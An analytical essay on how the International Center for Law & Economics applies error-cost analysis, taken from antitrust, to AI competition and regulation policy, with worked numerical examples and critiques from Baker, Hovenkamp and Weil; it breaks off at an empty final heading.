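# The error-cost framework of the International Center for Law &amp; Economics, applied to AI regulation

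## How error-cost analysis works and how it reached ICLE

The error-cost framework is a method for choosing between legal rules. Any rule will sometimes produce the wrong result, so the method compares rules by the likely cost of their mistakes plus the cost of administering them. American scholars of law and economics developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for antitrust, the law against monopoly and collusion. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation based in Portland, Oregon, has extended it to technology policy and now uses it to oppose most AI-specific regulation.

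Geoffrey Manne, a former law professor who once worked in Microsoft's legal department, founded ICLE and is its president. His co-author Joshua Wright taught law at George Mason University and sat on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, from January 2013 to August 2015. According to Fortune's *Google loses its friend at FTC* (2015), critics saw Wright as an ally of Google, and he had promised when he joined the commission to stay out of matters involving the company for two years. ICLE's *About Us* says that the organization is privately funded, has the support of "industry partners", takes no government grants and does no contract research. ICLE does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, found some of them in tax filings: the Charles Koch Institute ($592,000 in 2021), the Sarah Scaife Foundation ($125,000 in 2022) and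 a technology trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association ($100,000 in 2022). Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), a list of the groups that get the largest contributions from the company's US policy team, includes ICLE under its legal name, International Policy Network, without giving an amount. These ties do not make the arithmetic below wrong, but they are a reason to check closely the numbers used in it.

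### Two errors and three costs

A court or regulator that faces an unfamiliar practice can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or Type I error, is condemning, banning or deterring beneficial conduct. A false negative, or Type II error, is allowing harmful conduct or failing to deter it.

| | Conduct is in fact beneficial | Conduct is in fact harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbid it** | False positive (Type I) | Correct |
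| **Allow it** | Correct | False negative (Type II) |

Both definitions include deterrence. If a firm shelves a good product because its lawyers worry about liability, that counts as a false positive even if no court ever considers the product. In the 2020 book chapter *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, Manne argues that these long-run effects are probably the largest part of the cost of error, because a precedent or regulation applies to everyone who comes later as well as the parties to one dispute.

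Manne adds a third cost to those of the two kinds of error: administering the system, which includes making and enforcing rules, collecting evidence and complying. The best rule has the lowest expected combined cost, so it may not be the most accurate one. Some conduct does too little harm to justify the cost of catching it. As the antitrust scholar Frank Easterbrook put it, "We do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets."

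### Rules, standards and timing

Anyone designing a law for a new technology must decide when to intervene and how precisely to write the law. An ex ante rule, such as a licensing or assessment mandate, sets a requirement or prohibition before any harm occurs. Case-by-case (ex post) enforcement applies general law to particular conduct, usually after someone alleges harm.

How precise to make the law is a separate choice. A speed limit of 60 is a precise rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a general standard. Police can easily apply the speed limit and drivers can plan around it, but it penalises some safe drivers and misses a dangerous one doing 55 on ice. A court applying the standard can take the ice into account, but the trial takes longer and drivers are less sure beforehand what the law requires. The two choices can combine in any way. American courts treat naked price-fixing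 between rivals as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the particular agreement did any good. This is a precise rule applied after the event. The courts judge most other business conduct under the "rule of reason", a standard that has them weigh its effects on competition.

Error-cost analysis was originally about the choice between precise rules and general standards. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, defined a "social loss function", the sum of everything society loses under a given body of law. Its main terms were the loss from activities society wants to prevent, the loss from deterring desirable activities, and the cost of producing and enforcing rules, including litigation. Lawmakers were to minimize this sum by choosing how many rules to write into statutes and how many to leave to judges. Because nobody can foresee every circumstance, rules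 that replace a standard will always cover some conduct they should not and miss some they should cover. Rules also go out of date faster than standards as technology changes. Manne relies heavily on this last point, but concedes that standards deter less effectively and cost more to administer.

### From predatory pricing to innovation

Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick brought the method into antitrust in 1979 to address predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm cuts its prices to drive out a rival and plans to raise them afterwards. A court can see the price cut, but healthy competition also lowers prices, and the court has to guess whether the later increase will come. Joskow and Klevorick proposed choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost of error and implementation for the market in question. They also concluded that no single rule would be best in every market. People who apply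 the method to a new field usually give this caveat less attention than it deserves.

*The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) extended the approach to all of antitrust law. Easterbrook, then a professor at the University of Chicago and later a federal judge, thought that firms mostly find good practices by trial and error and often cannot say why they work. In his account, rivals who lose out sue at once, years before economists can explain why a practice works. The judge, who knows less about the business than the parties do, hears no convincing defence and condemns the practice.

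Easterbrook did not expect longer trials to help. He wanted courts to use simple presumptions, or "filters", to remove weak cases early. A plaintiff would have to show that the defendant had market power and that the practice could enrich the defendant by harming consumers. If the practice had possible benefits, the court would then ask whether firms in the industry operated differently from one another, whether the evidence was consistent with a fall in output, and who was suing. A lawsuit from a business rival is often a sign that the practice benefits consumers. Only a case that passed all five filters would get a full inquiry.

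Manne, drawing on earlier work with Wright, sets out the assumptions behind Easterbrook's version as follows:

1. Errors of both kinds are inevitable, because efficient conduct and anticompetitive conduct are hard to tell apart.
2. False positives generally cost society more than false negatives, because market forces at least partly correct a monopoly that a court wrongly tolerates and do nothing to correct a wrongful condemnation.
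3. The best rules minimise the expected cost of error while staying simple enough for courts to administer.

A supporter of vigorous enforcement could accept that errors are inevitable and that rules should be simple. The framework leans towards leniency because it also assumes that false positives do more harm than false negatives, which is open to dispute. Hylton (2009), in *The Error Cost Approach to Section 2 Legal Standards*, adopts this assumption as a presumption for monopoly cases but grants that it is "ultimately an empirical question". There is also a minor dispute over who deserves credit for the framework. Jonathan Baker, a critic of the conservative school in antitrust, credits it to Joskow and Klevorick. Manne replies that Easterbrook cited them, applied the method far more widely and was the first to argue that antitrust leans towards false positives and that these do more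 harm.

Manne and Wright then applied the argument to new technology in a working paper, *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy* (2009), and an article, *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* (2010). They described a recurring sequence in which a firm does something novel, economists explain it as monopoly, courts turn hostile, and later research finds benefits that everyone had missed. They attributed this to economists' career incentives, which in their view reward building models of inefficiency, and to firms' difficulty in justifying practices that evolved by trial and error. If they are right, early estimates of the harm from novel practices are systematically too high. The framework's extension to AI depends on this generalisation from the history of antitrust.

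Manne and Wright also rejected a common reading of Easterbrook, that error-cost analysis favours the rule of reason for most conduct. They agreed that courts should not condemn innovation *per se*, but they did not want generalist judges weighing the latest economic theory case by case, and proposed five simple rules instead. By 2020 Manne was writing that the framework leads naturally to the rule of reason for most types of conduct, and that case-by-case adjudication is itself a way of avoiding error costs. The two positions are compatible if courts apply filters first and reserve full inquiry for the cases that remain. But given the shift in emphasis, readers should not assume that the framework guarantees case-by-case enforcement.

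### The calculation

Let *p* be the probability that some conduct is harmful, C1 the cost of a false positive and C2 the cost of a false negative. Suppose for the moment that the decision-maker can only forbid or allow. Forbidding is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. Allowing is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × C2. Forbidding is the cheaper choice when

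(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2,

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary American civil cases. If a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative, the threshold rises to 75%. If a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, it drops to 10%. Manne cites Murat Mungan and Wright, who argue that antitrust courts should require a higher standard of proof than "more likely than not". Their conclusion depends on Easterbrook's assumption about the relative costs of the two errors.

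Easterbrook's best-known calculation counts errors but leaves out their costs. He assumes that 5% of tying arrangements, in which a seller makes customers take one product in order to get another, are harmful, and that courts err 10% of the time. Out of a hundred arrangements, the courts would condemn about nine and a half good ones and catch four and a half bad ones. Because the framework ranks policies by cost, these counts alone don't justify leaving tying alone. Setting aside the expense of the courts, enforcement on these figures is still better than doing nothing if a false negative costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a false positive.

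Real legal systems have a third option, which is to look at cases individually. Its expected cost is

(1 − *p*) × *a* × C1 + *p* × *b* × C2 + K,

where *a* is the share of beneficial conduct that reviewers wrongly forbid, *b* the share of harmful conduct that they wrongly allow, and K the cost of running the review.

In an invented example, officials can ban, permit or review a class of new AI products, one in five of which would do harm (*p* = 0.2). Blocking a good product costs society 50 units, and admitting a harmful one costs 100. Reviewers would reject 10% of the good products and pass 30% of the harmful ones, and review would cost 5 units per product to run. The example assumes that a blanket ban and blanket permission cost nothing to run, which makes both look slightly better than they are.

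Banning everything costs 0.8 × 50 = 40 per product on average. Allowing everything costs 0.2 × 100 = 20. Review costs 4 for its false positives, 6 for its false negatives and 5 to run, for a total of 15, which is the lowest of the three. The next case makes a harmful product ten times as damaging and keeps every other number the same.

| Policy | Expected cost when C2 = 100 | Expected cost when C2 = 1,000 |
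|---|---|---|
| Ban everything | 40 | 40 |
| Allow everything | 20 | 200 |
| Case-by-case review | 15 | 69 |

The ban now has the lowest cost, even though four products in five are good. Review costs 69 units, 60 of which come from harmful products that reviewers approve. With the other figures fixed, review is the best policy for any C2 between roughly 64 and 517. If reviewers approved only 10% of the harmful products, review would cost 29 units in the high-damage case, which is again less than the ban. The example favors review in one respect, because it assumes that reviewers who stop a harmful product do so before it has hurt anyone. Enforcement after the fact allows some of the damage even when the court rules correctly.

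### Where the numbers come from

Manne takes the distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921, and adds a third category, ignorance. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so the calculations above apply as written. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and has to use judgement to estimate *p*. Under ignorance, the decision-maker knows neither. Manne thinks ignorance is the usual condition in antitrust, because the same conduct can help in one setting and harm in another, and because nobody can measure the long-run effects of novel conduct.

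Under the framework, decision-makers who lack knowledge start with a rough belief and revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. They multiply the prior odds of harm by how much likelier the evidence is if the conduct is harmful than if it is not. In the invented example, the prior odds are 1 to 4. If a study finds a pattern three times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a good one, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. With C1 at 50 and C2 at 100, the threshold is one third, so officials who can only forbid or allow would switch from allowing the product to forbidding it. Evidence costs money, and a sensible decision-maker stops gathering it when another study would cost more than the errors it is likely to prevent. Manne thinks judges revise the common law in this way, slowly adjusting doctrine to new cases and new economics.

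Updating needs a starting point, however, and under ignorance that starting point is a presumption. If *p*, C1 and C2 are as unknowable as Manne says, a belief about which error is worse replaces measurement and decides close cases. The method itself is neutral, since the same formula led first to review and then, when one input changed, to a ban. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts decision theory as "a neutral economic tool" and objects only to the assumptions about markets and institutions that conservatives use with it. Baker argues that these assumptions overstate false positives, understate false negatives and exaggerate the costs of legal rules.

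## Why ICLE thinks wrongful intervention costs more than wrongful inaction

Manne takes the assumption that false positives usually cost society more than false negatives from Easterbrook, who gave three grounds for it in 1984.

Easterbrook started from the view that most cooperation between firms is useful or at least harmless, so a court that allows a practice it does not understand will seldom allow a bad one. Economists can usually describe conditions under which an ordinary practice would hurt consumers, but courts that look for those cases will deter many good practices.

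Easterbrook argued that the loss from a false negative shrinks with time, because a monopolist's high prices attract rivals, who eventually bring prices down. A mistaken judgment does not correct itself this way. Once the Supreme Court condemns a useful practice, any other firm that adopts it risks a lawsuit, so firms that were never in court give it up too. Easterbrook admitted that market correction "may be a long time coming", and thought the purpose of antitrust was to speed it up.

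Manne's remaining argument was that wrongful intervention causes the larger loss. A practice that cuts costs saves money on every unit sold, while monopoly, on this accounting, causes a loss only on the sales that higher prices drive away. Suppose an industry sells 100 units at their cost of $10 each. A merger lowers the cost by 10 cents but lets the merged firm charge $11, and sales fall to 90. The firm saves $9 in costs and the lost sales waste about $5, so society gains about $4. Customers, however, are about $95 worse off, mostly because they pay an extra dollar on each of the 90 units they still buy. The argument therefore works only if moving a dollar from customers to shareholders counts as no loss, which fits badly with Manne's own statement that antitrust decision-makers are there to maximise consumer welfare.

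### What innovation adds

Manne and Wright argue that innovation makes false positives more likely and more harmful. It makes them more likely because of a tendency, which the economist Ronald Coase complained about in 1972, to mistake unfamiliar practices for monopoly. The harm is greater because a ruling against one new business model also discourages firms from developing the next one.

The cases Baker collects in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* show that innovation also raises the cost of false negatives. Microsoft protected Windows by shutting out rival browsers and the Java programming language, which threatened to make the choice of operating system matter less. An Ohio newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, obstructed a competitor that used radio, then a new technology. Visa and MasterCard stopped their member banks from issuing rival cards with new features. In each case,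 if a court had let the conduct continue, consumers would have lost a new technology as well as lower prices. A market's novelty is therefore a reason to expect both kinds of error to be more costly, and Manne and Wright need a further argument to show that the cost of false positives grows faster.

### How long monopolies and mistakes last

Baker accepts that new competitors erode market power where entry is easy, but he denies that this happens often or fast enough to support a general presumption. General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox all lost their dominance, but they generally held it for decades. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990, and found that they had lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcement had ended 80% of them, so many would have lasted longer without it.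 Bad precedents, by contrast, can be short-lived. The Supreme Court abandoned one of its antitrust mistakes after seven years and another, the *Schwinn* decision on limits that manufacturers place on their distributors, after ten.

Manne responds by citing *Dr. Miles*, the 1911 decision that stopped manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices for their goods. An economist criticised its reasoning in 1916, and most economists had turned against it by 1960, but the Supreme Court did not overrule it until 2007. Baker replies that the Court weakened the ban in 1919 by allowing manufacturers to announce a price policy and stop supplying shops that ignored it.

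Scholars still disagree about whether *Dr. Miles* was a mistake. Alexander MacKay and David Smith compared states that kept the ban after 2007 with states that probably did not, across more than 1,000 categories of consumer products. Where prices changed, they were usually higher in the states without the ban, and output was usually lower. Baker takes this as a sign that the ban had been preventing harm, but Wright has questioned how much the study proves.

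The table shows how these durations affect the probability of harm above which a court should forbid the conduct. The figures are calculated on the assumption that a monopoly and a bad precedent do equal harm each year, with future losses discounted at 5% a year.

| | Monopoly would last 8 years | Monopoly would last 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad precedent would last 10 years** | 54% | 33% |
| **Bad precedent would last 96 years** | 75% | 56% |

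The case for leniency is strong only if a wrongful intervention lasts a very long time and a monopoly is fairly brief. Permissive rulings also set precedents, which weakens the objection Manne could make that a precedent binds the whole economy while a monopoly harms one market. For about a decade, American appeal courts mostly upheld deals in which makers of brand-name drugs paid generic rivals to delay competing products. The Federal Trade Commission put the cost to consumers at about $3.5 billion a year, and the Supreme Court did not reject the lenient approach until 2013.

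Manne has a better answer that does not depend on how fast rivals enter. Customers, suppliers and competitors notice a monopoly and complain, and another enforcer or a private plaintiff can take up the case. A product that a firm never launched leaves no evidence and no one to sue on its behalf. Manne adds that firms obey the clearest and harshest bans most carefully, so courts get the fewest chances to reconsider them. This asymmetry is real, although secret cartels are also hard to detect. The argument is strongest against outright bans and weaker against standards that courts apply case by case.

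In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp traces the confidence that markets correct themselves to work that George Stigler and Milton Friedman did mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. That work favoured models in which competition nearly always wins unless government restrains it. In an article with Fiona Scott Morton, Hovenkamp argued that later evidence supports the opposite presumption. They noted that markups had risen since the 1980s and that profits had grown from 2% to 14% of the economy in three decades.

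Manne disputes both the history and the evidence. He says that Chicago economists did much to expose the limits of the perfect-competition model, and that Easterbrook claimed only that markets correct monopoly more readily than the legal system corrects its own mistakes. He cites research finding that concentration rose nationally but fell locally, because large chains were opening branches in new places. He also cites a survey, co-written by Scott Morton herself, that gives little weight in policy debates to correlations between concentration and market outcomes.

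These replies weaken the case that market power has spread, but they do not measure how quickly markets correct it. Manne concedes that evidence for Easterbrook's presumption is hard to find, says that evidence against it is "just as unavailable", and counts the shortage in the presumption's favour. But ignorance about both costs gives no reason to lean either way, so a preference for inaction has to rest on another argument, such as the one about invisible victims.

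### A higher standard of proof

Wright and Mungan (2021) find in *The Easterbrook Theorem* that, if Easterbrook was right, monopoly cases call for a stricter standard of proof than the usual "more likely than not". They reached a similar result in an earlier paper by considering deterrence. Antitrust law has to discourage harmful conduct without discouraging beneficial conduct that resembles it, and a low standard of proof discourages both. By contrast, most proposals for dealing with Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google would make it easier for plaintiffs to win.

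Wright and Mungan take Easterbrook's assumption "as given", call it very difficult to test, and defend it only briefly, so their result is not evidence for the asymmetry. They also note, correctly, that the Supreme Court has built Easterbrook's view into antitrust law, but this shows only that American judges accept the view, not that it is right.

### Data and entry in AI markets

Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to AI in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, submitted to the US Justice Department in July. They considered over-enforcement the bigger current threat. They mainly disputed the theory of data-network effects, in which a firm with many users collects more data, improves its product and attracts more users, until newcomers cannot catch up. If that theory held for AI, new competitors would not correct an early false negative.

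They replied that extra data brings diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most, and that careful selection or synthetic data can make up for having less of it. Their best evidence was that ChatGPT reportedly drew 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot Bard, even though Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI. They also warned that holding back the large platforms could protect OpenAI from its most serious potential competitors.

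In November, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) sent Japan's competition authority a similar text under the same title, with a new section on chips. The authority had noted that Nvidia held about 80% of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most AI models. Manne, Auer and colleagues pointed to competition from AMD and Intel, and to Google, Amazon and others that were designing their own chips. They also argued that Japanese-language data gave local companies an advantage over global ones. This fits the claim that relevant data is more useful than bulk data, but it also implies that control of the right data can matter a good deal.

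### When the incumbent buys the entrant

A market can correct a monopoly only if competitors enter, and a dominant firm can often buy a potential competitor first. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and each firm would earn $35 million if a start-up entered. Entry would cost the monopolist $65 million a year and earn the start-up $35 million, so both gain from a sale at any price between those amounts. Customers, who have no say in the sale, lose the lower prices that competition would have brought. The monopolist can use the profits that should attract competitors to buy them out. In one American case, the maker of a drug for infantile spasms outbid other firms for the US rights to the only competing product. After the Federal Trade Commission sued, the company paid $100 million and had to license the product to a competitor.

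Manne and colleagues say that no solid evidence shows such "killer acquisitions" to be a significant risk in AI. They add that the prospect of a sale encourages people to found and finance start-ups. This is plausible, although it may also steer founders towards inventions that suit the market leader. On AI partnerships, they argue from the small size of the stakes. Amazon had reportedly put $4 billion into Anthropic, then valued at $18.4 billion, and took no board seat. Microsoft had put $16 million into Mistral, valued at $2.1 billion. Neither stake brought control, but a developer that gets its money and computing power from a larger company may still hesitate to compete hard against it.

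Civil-society critics of the large technology companies argue that a handful of firms already control the chips, cloud computing and distribution that AI developers need. They also argue that regulators waited too long with earlier digital platforms and will again be too late if they act only after harm occurs.

Evidence from the AI market in late 2026 partly supports each side. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that a Google model had taken the lead. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, which came from China, was about three months behind the best closed models.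 The lead changes hands quickly, as ICLE said it would, and two of the top three developers started as newcomers.

Rankings measure quality, however, and are weak evidence about prices or how easily a fourth company could join. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion. A firm with those losses is not collecting monopoly profits, but few challengers could afford to match them. Google's recovery supports ICLE's prediction that the big platforms would supply much of the competition, but it also makes their existing resources look more valuable than the comparison between ChatGPT and Bard suggested.

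### Meta AI, WhatsApp and the "symmetrical" risks

In 2026 ICLE sent comments on chatbots and AI agents to France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, and used a dispute over WhatsApp as its main example. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025 because Meta had built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. The assistant appears in the search bar and users cannot remove it, though they can open separate chats with competing assistants. The Italian authority suspected tying, meaning that Meta was using its strength in messaging to gain an advantage in AI.

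The case widened in October 2025, when Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main product is an AI assistant from WhatsApp's business service. Meta said that the service exists for businesses to talk to customers and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources. Italy ordered Meta in December to suspend the terms, and Brazil's authority also ordered a suspension. The European Commission notified Meta in 2026 that it might impose interim measures too.

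ICLE accepts that existing law on tying can deal with the case, but doubts that building Meta AI into WhatsApp does much harm. It puts Meta AI's share of the market at about 0.2% in the year to March 2025 and below 1% in January 2026. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% to 65% over the same dates as Google's Gemini grew. If the Meta AI figures count website visits, as traffic estimates commonly do, they leave out conversations inside WhatsApp, which are the ones in dispute.

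A low share for Meta AI is also little help in assessing the ban on competing assistants. ChatGPT can reach its users in other ways, but ICLE itself lists smaller services, including Luzia and Zapia, that lack their own distribution channels. Self-correction relies on these entrants. An interim order is a poor example of the error Easterbrook feared, because an authority can lift it far more easily than the Supreme Court can overrule itself.

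In its French submission, ICLE describes late and premature intervention as "two symmetrical risks", but it says only that authorities can err in both directions. It never says that the two errors cost the same, as the phrase could suggest. Equal costs would put the threshold back at 50% and remove the basis for Wright and Mungan's stricter standard of proof. ICLE's advice still favours restraint. It asks the authority not to presume that integration is harmful and not to add new obligations, and it suggests that too little oversight of the big platforms may not be the greater danger. The change from its older position is mostly one of tone. The one substantive concession is that delay can allow anticompetitive conduct "to entrench", a possibility to which Easterbrook gave much less weight.

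## Why ICLE prefers existing law and case-by-case enforcement to AI-specific rules

ICLE's advice on competition in AI markets stays close to Easterbrook. Most proposals to regulate AI, however, concern other harms, such as fraud, discrimination and accidents, and on these ICLE argues mainly in terms of costs and benefits. In June 2023 ICLE sent comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. The comments never mention error costs. They cite Easterbrook, but for his remark that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse".

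ICLE's later comments come closer to the framework. Writing to the White House science office in October 2025, ICLE warned of "targeting errors", meaning rules that prohibit beneficial uses (false positives) and also miss actual harms (false negatives). It cited Ehrlich and Posner on the cost of keeping rules up to date. In the summer of 2026, ICLE told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that enforcement against deception can produce "false positives and false negatives". Reading the rest of ICLE's AI policy as error-cost analysis is a fair interpretation, but none of these three submissions estimates how likely either error is or what it would cost.

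### One law for many technologies

NTIA's request for comments defined AI so broadly that it could have covered almost all software. ICLE uses the term "regulatory overaggregation" for grouping different technologies under one word and regulating them together. Chatbots, image generators and recommendation systems work differently and cause different kinds of harm. A rule that covers them all will restrict harmless products, and the compromises that keep it workable will leave some real harms unaddressed. ICLE prefers the American approach to intellectual property, which has separate statutes for copyright and patents.

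ICLE compares AI to cameras. If cameras were new, it argues, people could imagine many harms from them, but nobody would want a single accountability regime for all cameras. The law punishes secret filming, and if a burglar photographs a house before breaking in, it punishes the burglary. Likewise, a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers illegally should answer for discrimination, and a criminal who uses ChatGPT to commit fraud should answer for fraud.

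ICLE's legal model is the Betamax case of 1984. Film studios sued Sony because customers used its video recorders to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, by five votes to four, because the machine had "substantial noninfringing uses". ICLE adds, correctly, that the government never set up a licensing regime for video recorders, though Congress did regulate them in 1998 by requiring new analogue recorders to work with a copy-prevention system.

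The Betamax test also leaves out how bad the harmful uses are. This hardly matters for home taping, where one illegal copy does little damage, but a product with a million good uses and one disastrous use may still need restrictions. ICLE accepts strict control of a few items, such as switchblades and throwing stars, arguing that they have almost no lawful use. But governments also license explosives, which miners and builders use every day, because a single misuse can kill many people.

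The draft EU AI Act was ICLE's main example of overaggregation. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, banned some uses and required high-risk systems to pass a "conformity assessment", a check against legal standards. ICLE objected that the draft's definition of AI included office software and spam filters. That objection overstates the burden, because the draft left most such software with few or no duties. ICLE's point about predictive policing is better, because a ban on the AI version would leave the practice itself untouched if police could get 80% of the same results from a spreadsheet.

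ICLE also criticised proposed amendments that would have banned facial recognition in public places, even for finding lost children. The final Act, adopted in 2024, lets police use live facial recognition to search for missing people and trafficking victims, so legislators corrected that mistake before the law took effect.

### Licences and rivals' costs

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that the United States needed an AI regulator, and participants in the hearing discussed giving it the power to issue licenses. ICLE replied that licensing would delay new products and corrections to those already on sale. It doubted that one agency could understand both health care and transport.

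ICLE's main economic objection, which does not depend on OpenAI's motives, is that licensing protects established firms. It imagines a regulation that costs each company $1 million a year. That is 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $100 per customer for a company with 10,000. The larger company may even gain if its own costs rise by less than its price. For example, if a regulation adds $2 to the cost of each unit its rivals sell, and those rivals set the market price, a dominant firm can charge up to $2 more. ICLE takes this reasoning from the economist Oliver Williamson, who used it to explain why a large coal company might welcome higher wages across its industry.

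Some small firms have left a market because of compliance costs. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson describes a Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it did not have the means to comply.

Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When Weil (2024) assessed the bill in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, nobody had yet trained a model that large, and a company that could afford to train one could also afford $1 million for compliance. But the bill also covered cheaper models that could be expected to perform as well, so it might have reached smaller companies as training methods improved.

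Licensing reverses the default that ICLE wants, which is that people may try new technology without asking first and the law deals with problems as they appear. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, calls this default permissionless innovation, and ICLE quotes his warning that policy driven by hypothetical worst cases makes innovation less likely. Dickinson supports a similar position, arguing that legislators cannot gather all the local, changing information that a good rule for a new technology would need, and that American agencies now find rulemaking so slow that they avoid revising old rules.

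Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at ICLE, and Manne argue that if Amazon Prime had been a bad idea, customers would have ignored it and competitors would have gained, but a bad agency rule keeps the force of law. Their argument resembles Easterbrook's about court judgments.

Several American AI rules have nevertheless been short-lived. The Biden administration placed export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but according to Lawfare, President Trump rescinded the rule after returning to office. A court blocked Colorado's AI law before it took effect. Politics and litigation ended these rules before anyone had measured whether they worked. ICLE proposes that new AI regulations should expire or face periodic review, which would test whether they work without ruling out AI-specific regulation.

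### What existing law can do

ICLE does not want to exempt AI from the law. In 2023 it accepted that sector regulators should set standards for products in their own fields, so that a medical device must be safe whether or not it contains AI. It suggested that NTIA study product liability or strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. It also said licensing might suit narrow cases such as military weapons. In March 2025 ICLE proposed minimum federal transparency standards and closer scrutiny of high-risk uses in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. These proposals are closer to the EU's risk levels than ICLE's criticism of the EU suggests.

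In its October 2025 comments, ICLE argues that existing statutes already cover most AI harms. It cites an FTC order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. It also cites iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle allegations that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants.

These cases show that using software is no defence, but both were fairly easy. DoNotPay concerned advertising, and an age limit written into a program is simple to prove. Discrimination would be harder to prove if a model had learned from past hiring decisions to mark down older people, because it would contain no such instruction, and ICLE argues that developers often cannot explain a model's output. In a third case, closer to these difficult ones, the Justice Department supported tenants who said that a screening algorithm disadvantaged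 Black and Hispanic renters through its use of credit history.

ICLE also wants to change existing laws that assume a human operator. Aviation rules require pilots to hold medical certificates, which makes no sense for an autonomous aircraft. A federal car standard requires foot-operated brakes. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 before the regulator had decided. If the car was safe, the delay was a false positive caused by old law.

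ICLE would replace such requirements with performance standards, which might require proof that a car can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. These standards are also set in advance, so ICLE objects more to badly fitting rules than to all rules of this kind. Its position on lending is harder to reconcile with a preference for existing law. An existing statute requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whatever lending method they use. ICLE would let lenders comply by meeting set documentation and testing standards, even if nobody can fully interpret the model.

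In 2025, ICLE cited the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices as a reason not to write new laws. In its 2026 comments to the FTC, it took an even narrower view of what existing law covers, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot answers as speech, that an unfairness case over inaccurate answers would probably fail, and that companies' warnings about errors undercut most claims of deception. On this view, the FTC could still act against false advertising but could do little about harmful answers. ICLE expects competition to deal with many of those, and notes that Google quickly revised its chatbot after a public outcry over false outputs.

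### When the firm cannot pay

Enforcement after the event deters a firm only if the firm expects to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than safety regulation when firms know more than regulators about their own risks, and that it is usually cheaper to run because courts act only when someone has been hurt. He argued that regulation works better when the harm could exceed a firm's assets or when victims may be unable to sue, for example because they cannot tell who caused the harm. ICLE writes at length about regulators' limited knowledge and the costs of compliance, but much less about firms that cannot pay and victims who cannot trace the cause.

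Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It would not spend $50 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would leave society $150 million a year better off. If victims could trace the damage to the developer only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $5 million.

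Weil, whose article the Institute for Law & AI republished, shares ICLE's doubts about lists of required precautions and would make frontier developers strictly liable. But he argues that frontier AI creates uninsurable risks, because full compensation could bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. He therefore wants punitive damages, based on the uninsurable risk, when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests a catastrophe was reasonably likely. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the developer in the example had to insure against $100 billion of damage, an accurate premium would be about $100 million a year, and the $50 million precaution would pay for itself.

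Compulsory insurance brings back some control before release, since a developer that cannot find an insurer cannot release its model. For very large harms, liability seems to work only with an ex ante rule.

In response to the worry that strict liability would discourage innovation, Weil argues that it only makes developers pay for damage they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. But the economist William Nordhaus, whom ICLE cites in its 2023 comments, found that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. A developer that pays for all the harm and keeps little of the benefit will hold back some products worth having. This is a good reason to be careful with strict liability, though it is a remedy that ICLE itself suggested studying.

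Responsibility is also hard to trace. ICLE quotes NTIA's observation that a developer may not know how a customer collected its data, and that the customer may use the product in ways the developer never intended. ICLE uses this as an argument against licensing developers, but a court deciding whom to hold liable would face the same difficulty.

### Preemption and costs to other states

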